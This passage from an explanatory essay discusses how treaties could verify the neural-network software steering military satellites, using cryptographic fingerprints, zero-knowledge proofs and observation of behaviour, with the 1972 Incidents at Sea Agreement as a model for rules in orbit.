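The United States objected that nobody could verify the Russian and Chinese draft treaty, and that objection applies even more strongly to software. An inspector could examine a satellite before launch and find no weapon, but an upload could change its behaviour the following week. Militaries also won't show opponents their neural networks, because doing so would help opponents train against them.

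Cryptography offers part of an answer. A navy could publish a fingerprint of its network and limits without revealing either:

*h* = *H*(network, limits, *s*)

*H* is a hash function like the one that protects a satellite's log, and *s* is a random secret number that stops others from testing guesses about the files. After an accident, the navy could reveal the files to an agreed investigator, who would recalculate *h* to check whether anyone had changed them. A match would show that the files existed before the accident, but not that Petrel was using them. A secure chip on board could sign the fingerprint of the running program, but other countries would have to trust the chip and whoever built it.

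A zero-knowledge proof would go further by letting the navy prove a statement about a secret file without revealing it, for example that the network with fingerprint *h* produces a certain command from certain sensor readings. This method is more practical for a tiny network like the one on InnoCube than for a large one. The proof still wouldn't establish that the readings were genuine or that no other program could control the thrusters.

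Watching what satellites do is simpler. If a satellite stays at least the promised distance away in 30 comparable encounters, observers can be 95 percent confident that it comes closer in fewer than about one in ten. But all 30 would probably take place in peacetime, so they would reveal little about a conflict mode that outsiders have never seen in use. Observation therefore works best for rules that are the same in every mode.

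The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of this kind for warships in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, required warning signals for certain manoeuvres, and set up regular meetings to discuss incidents. It did not limit weapons, and each crew could see whether the other was following the rules. A similar agreement for orbit could require notice before a close approach, a duty officer who answers at any hour, and a minimum distance from missile-warning satellites. Tracking stations could check whether satellites kept that distance, whether a person or a network was steering, and neither side would have to reveal its software. In its July *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the Secure World Foundation noted that many delegations had stressed the value of sharing information.
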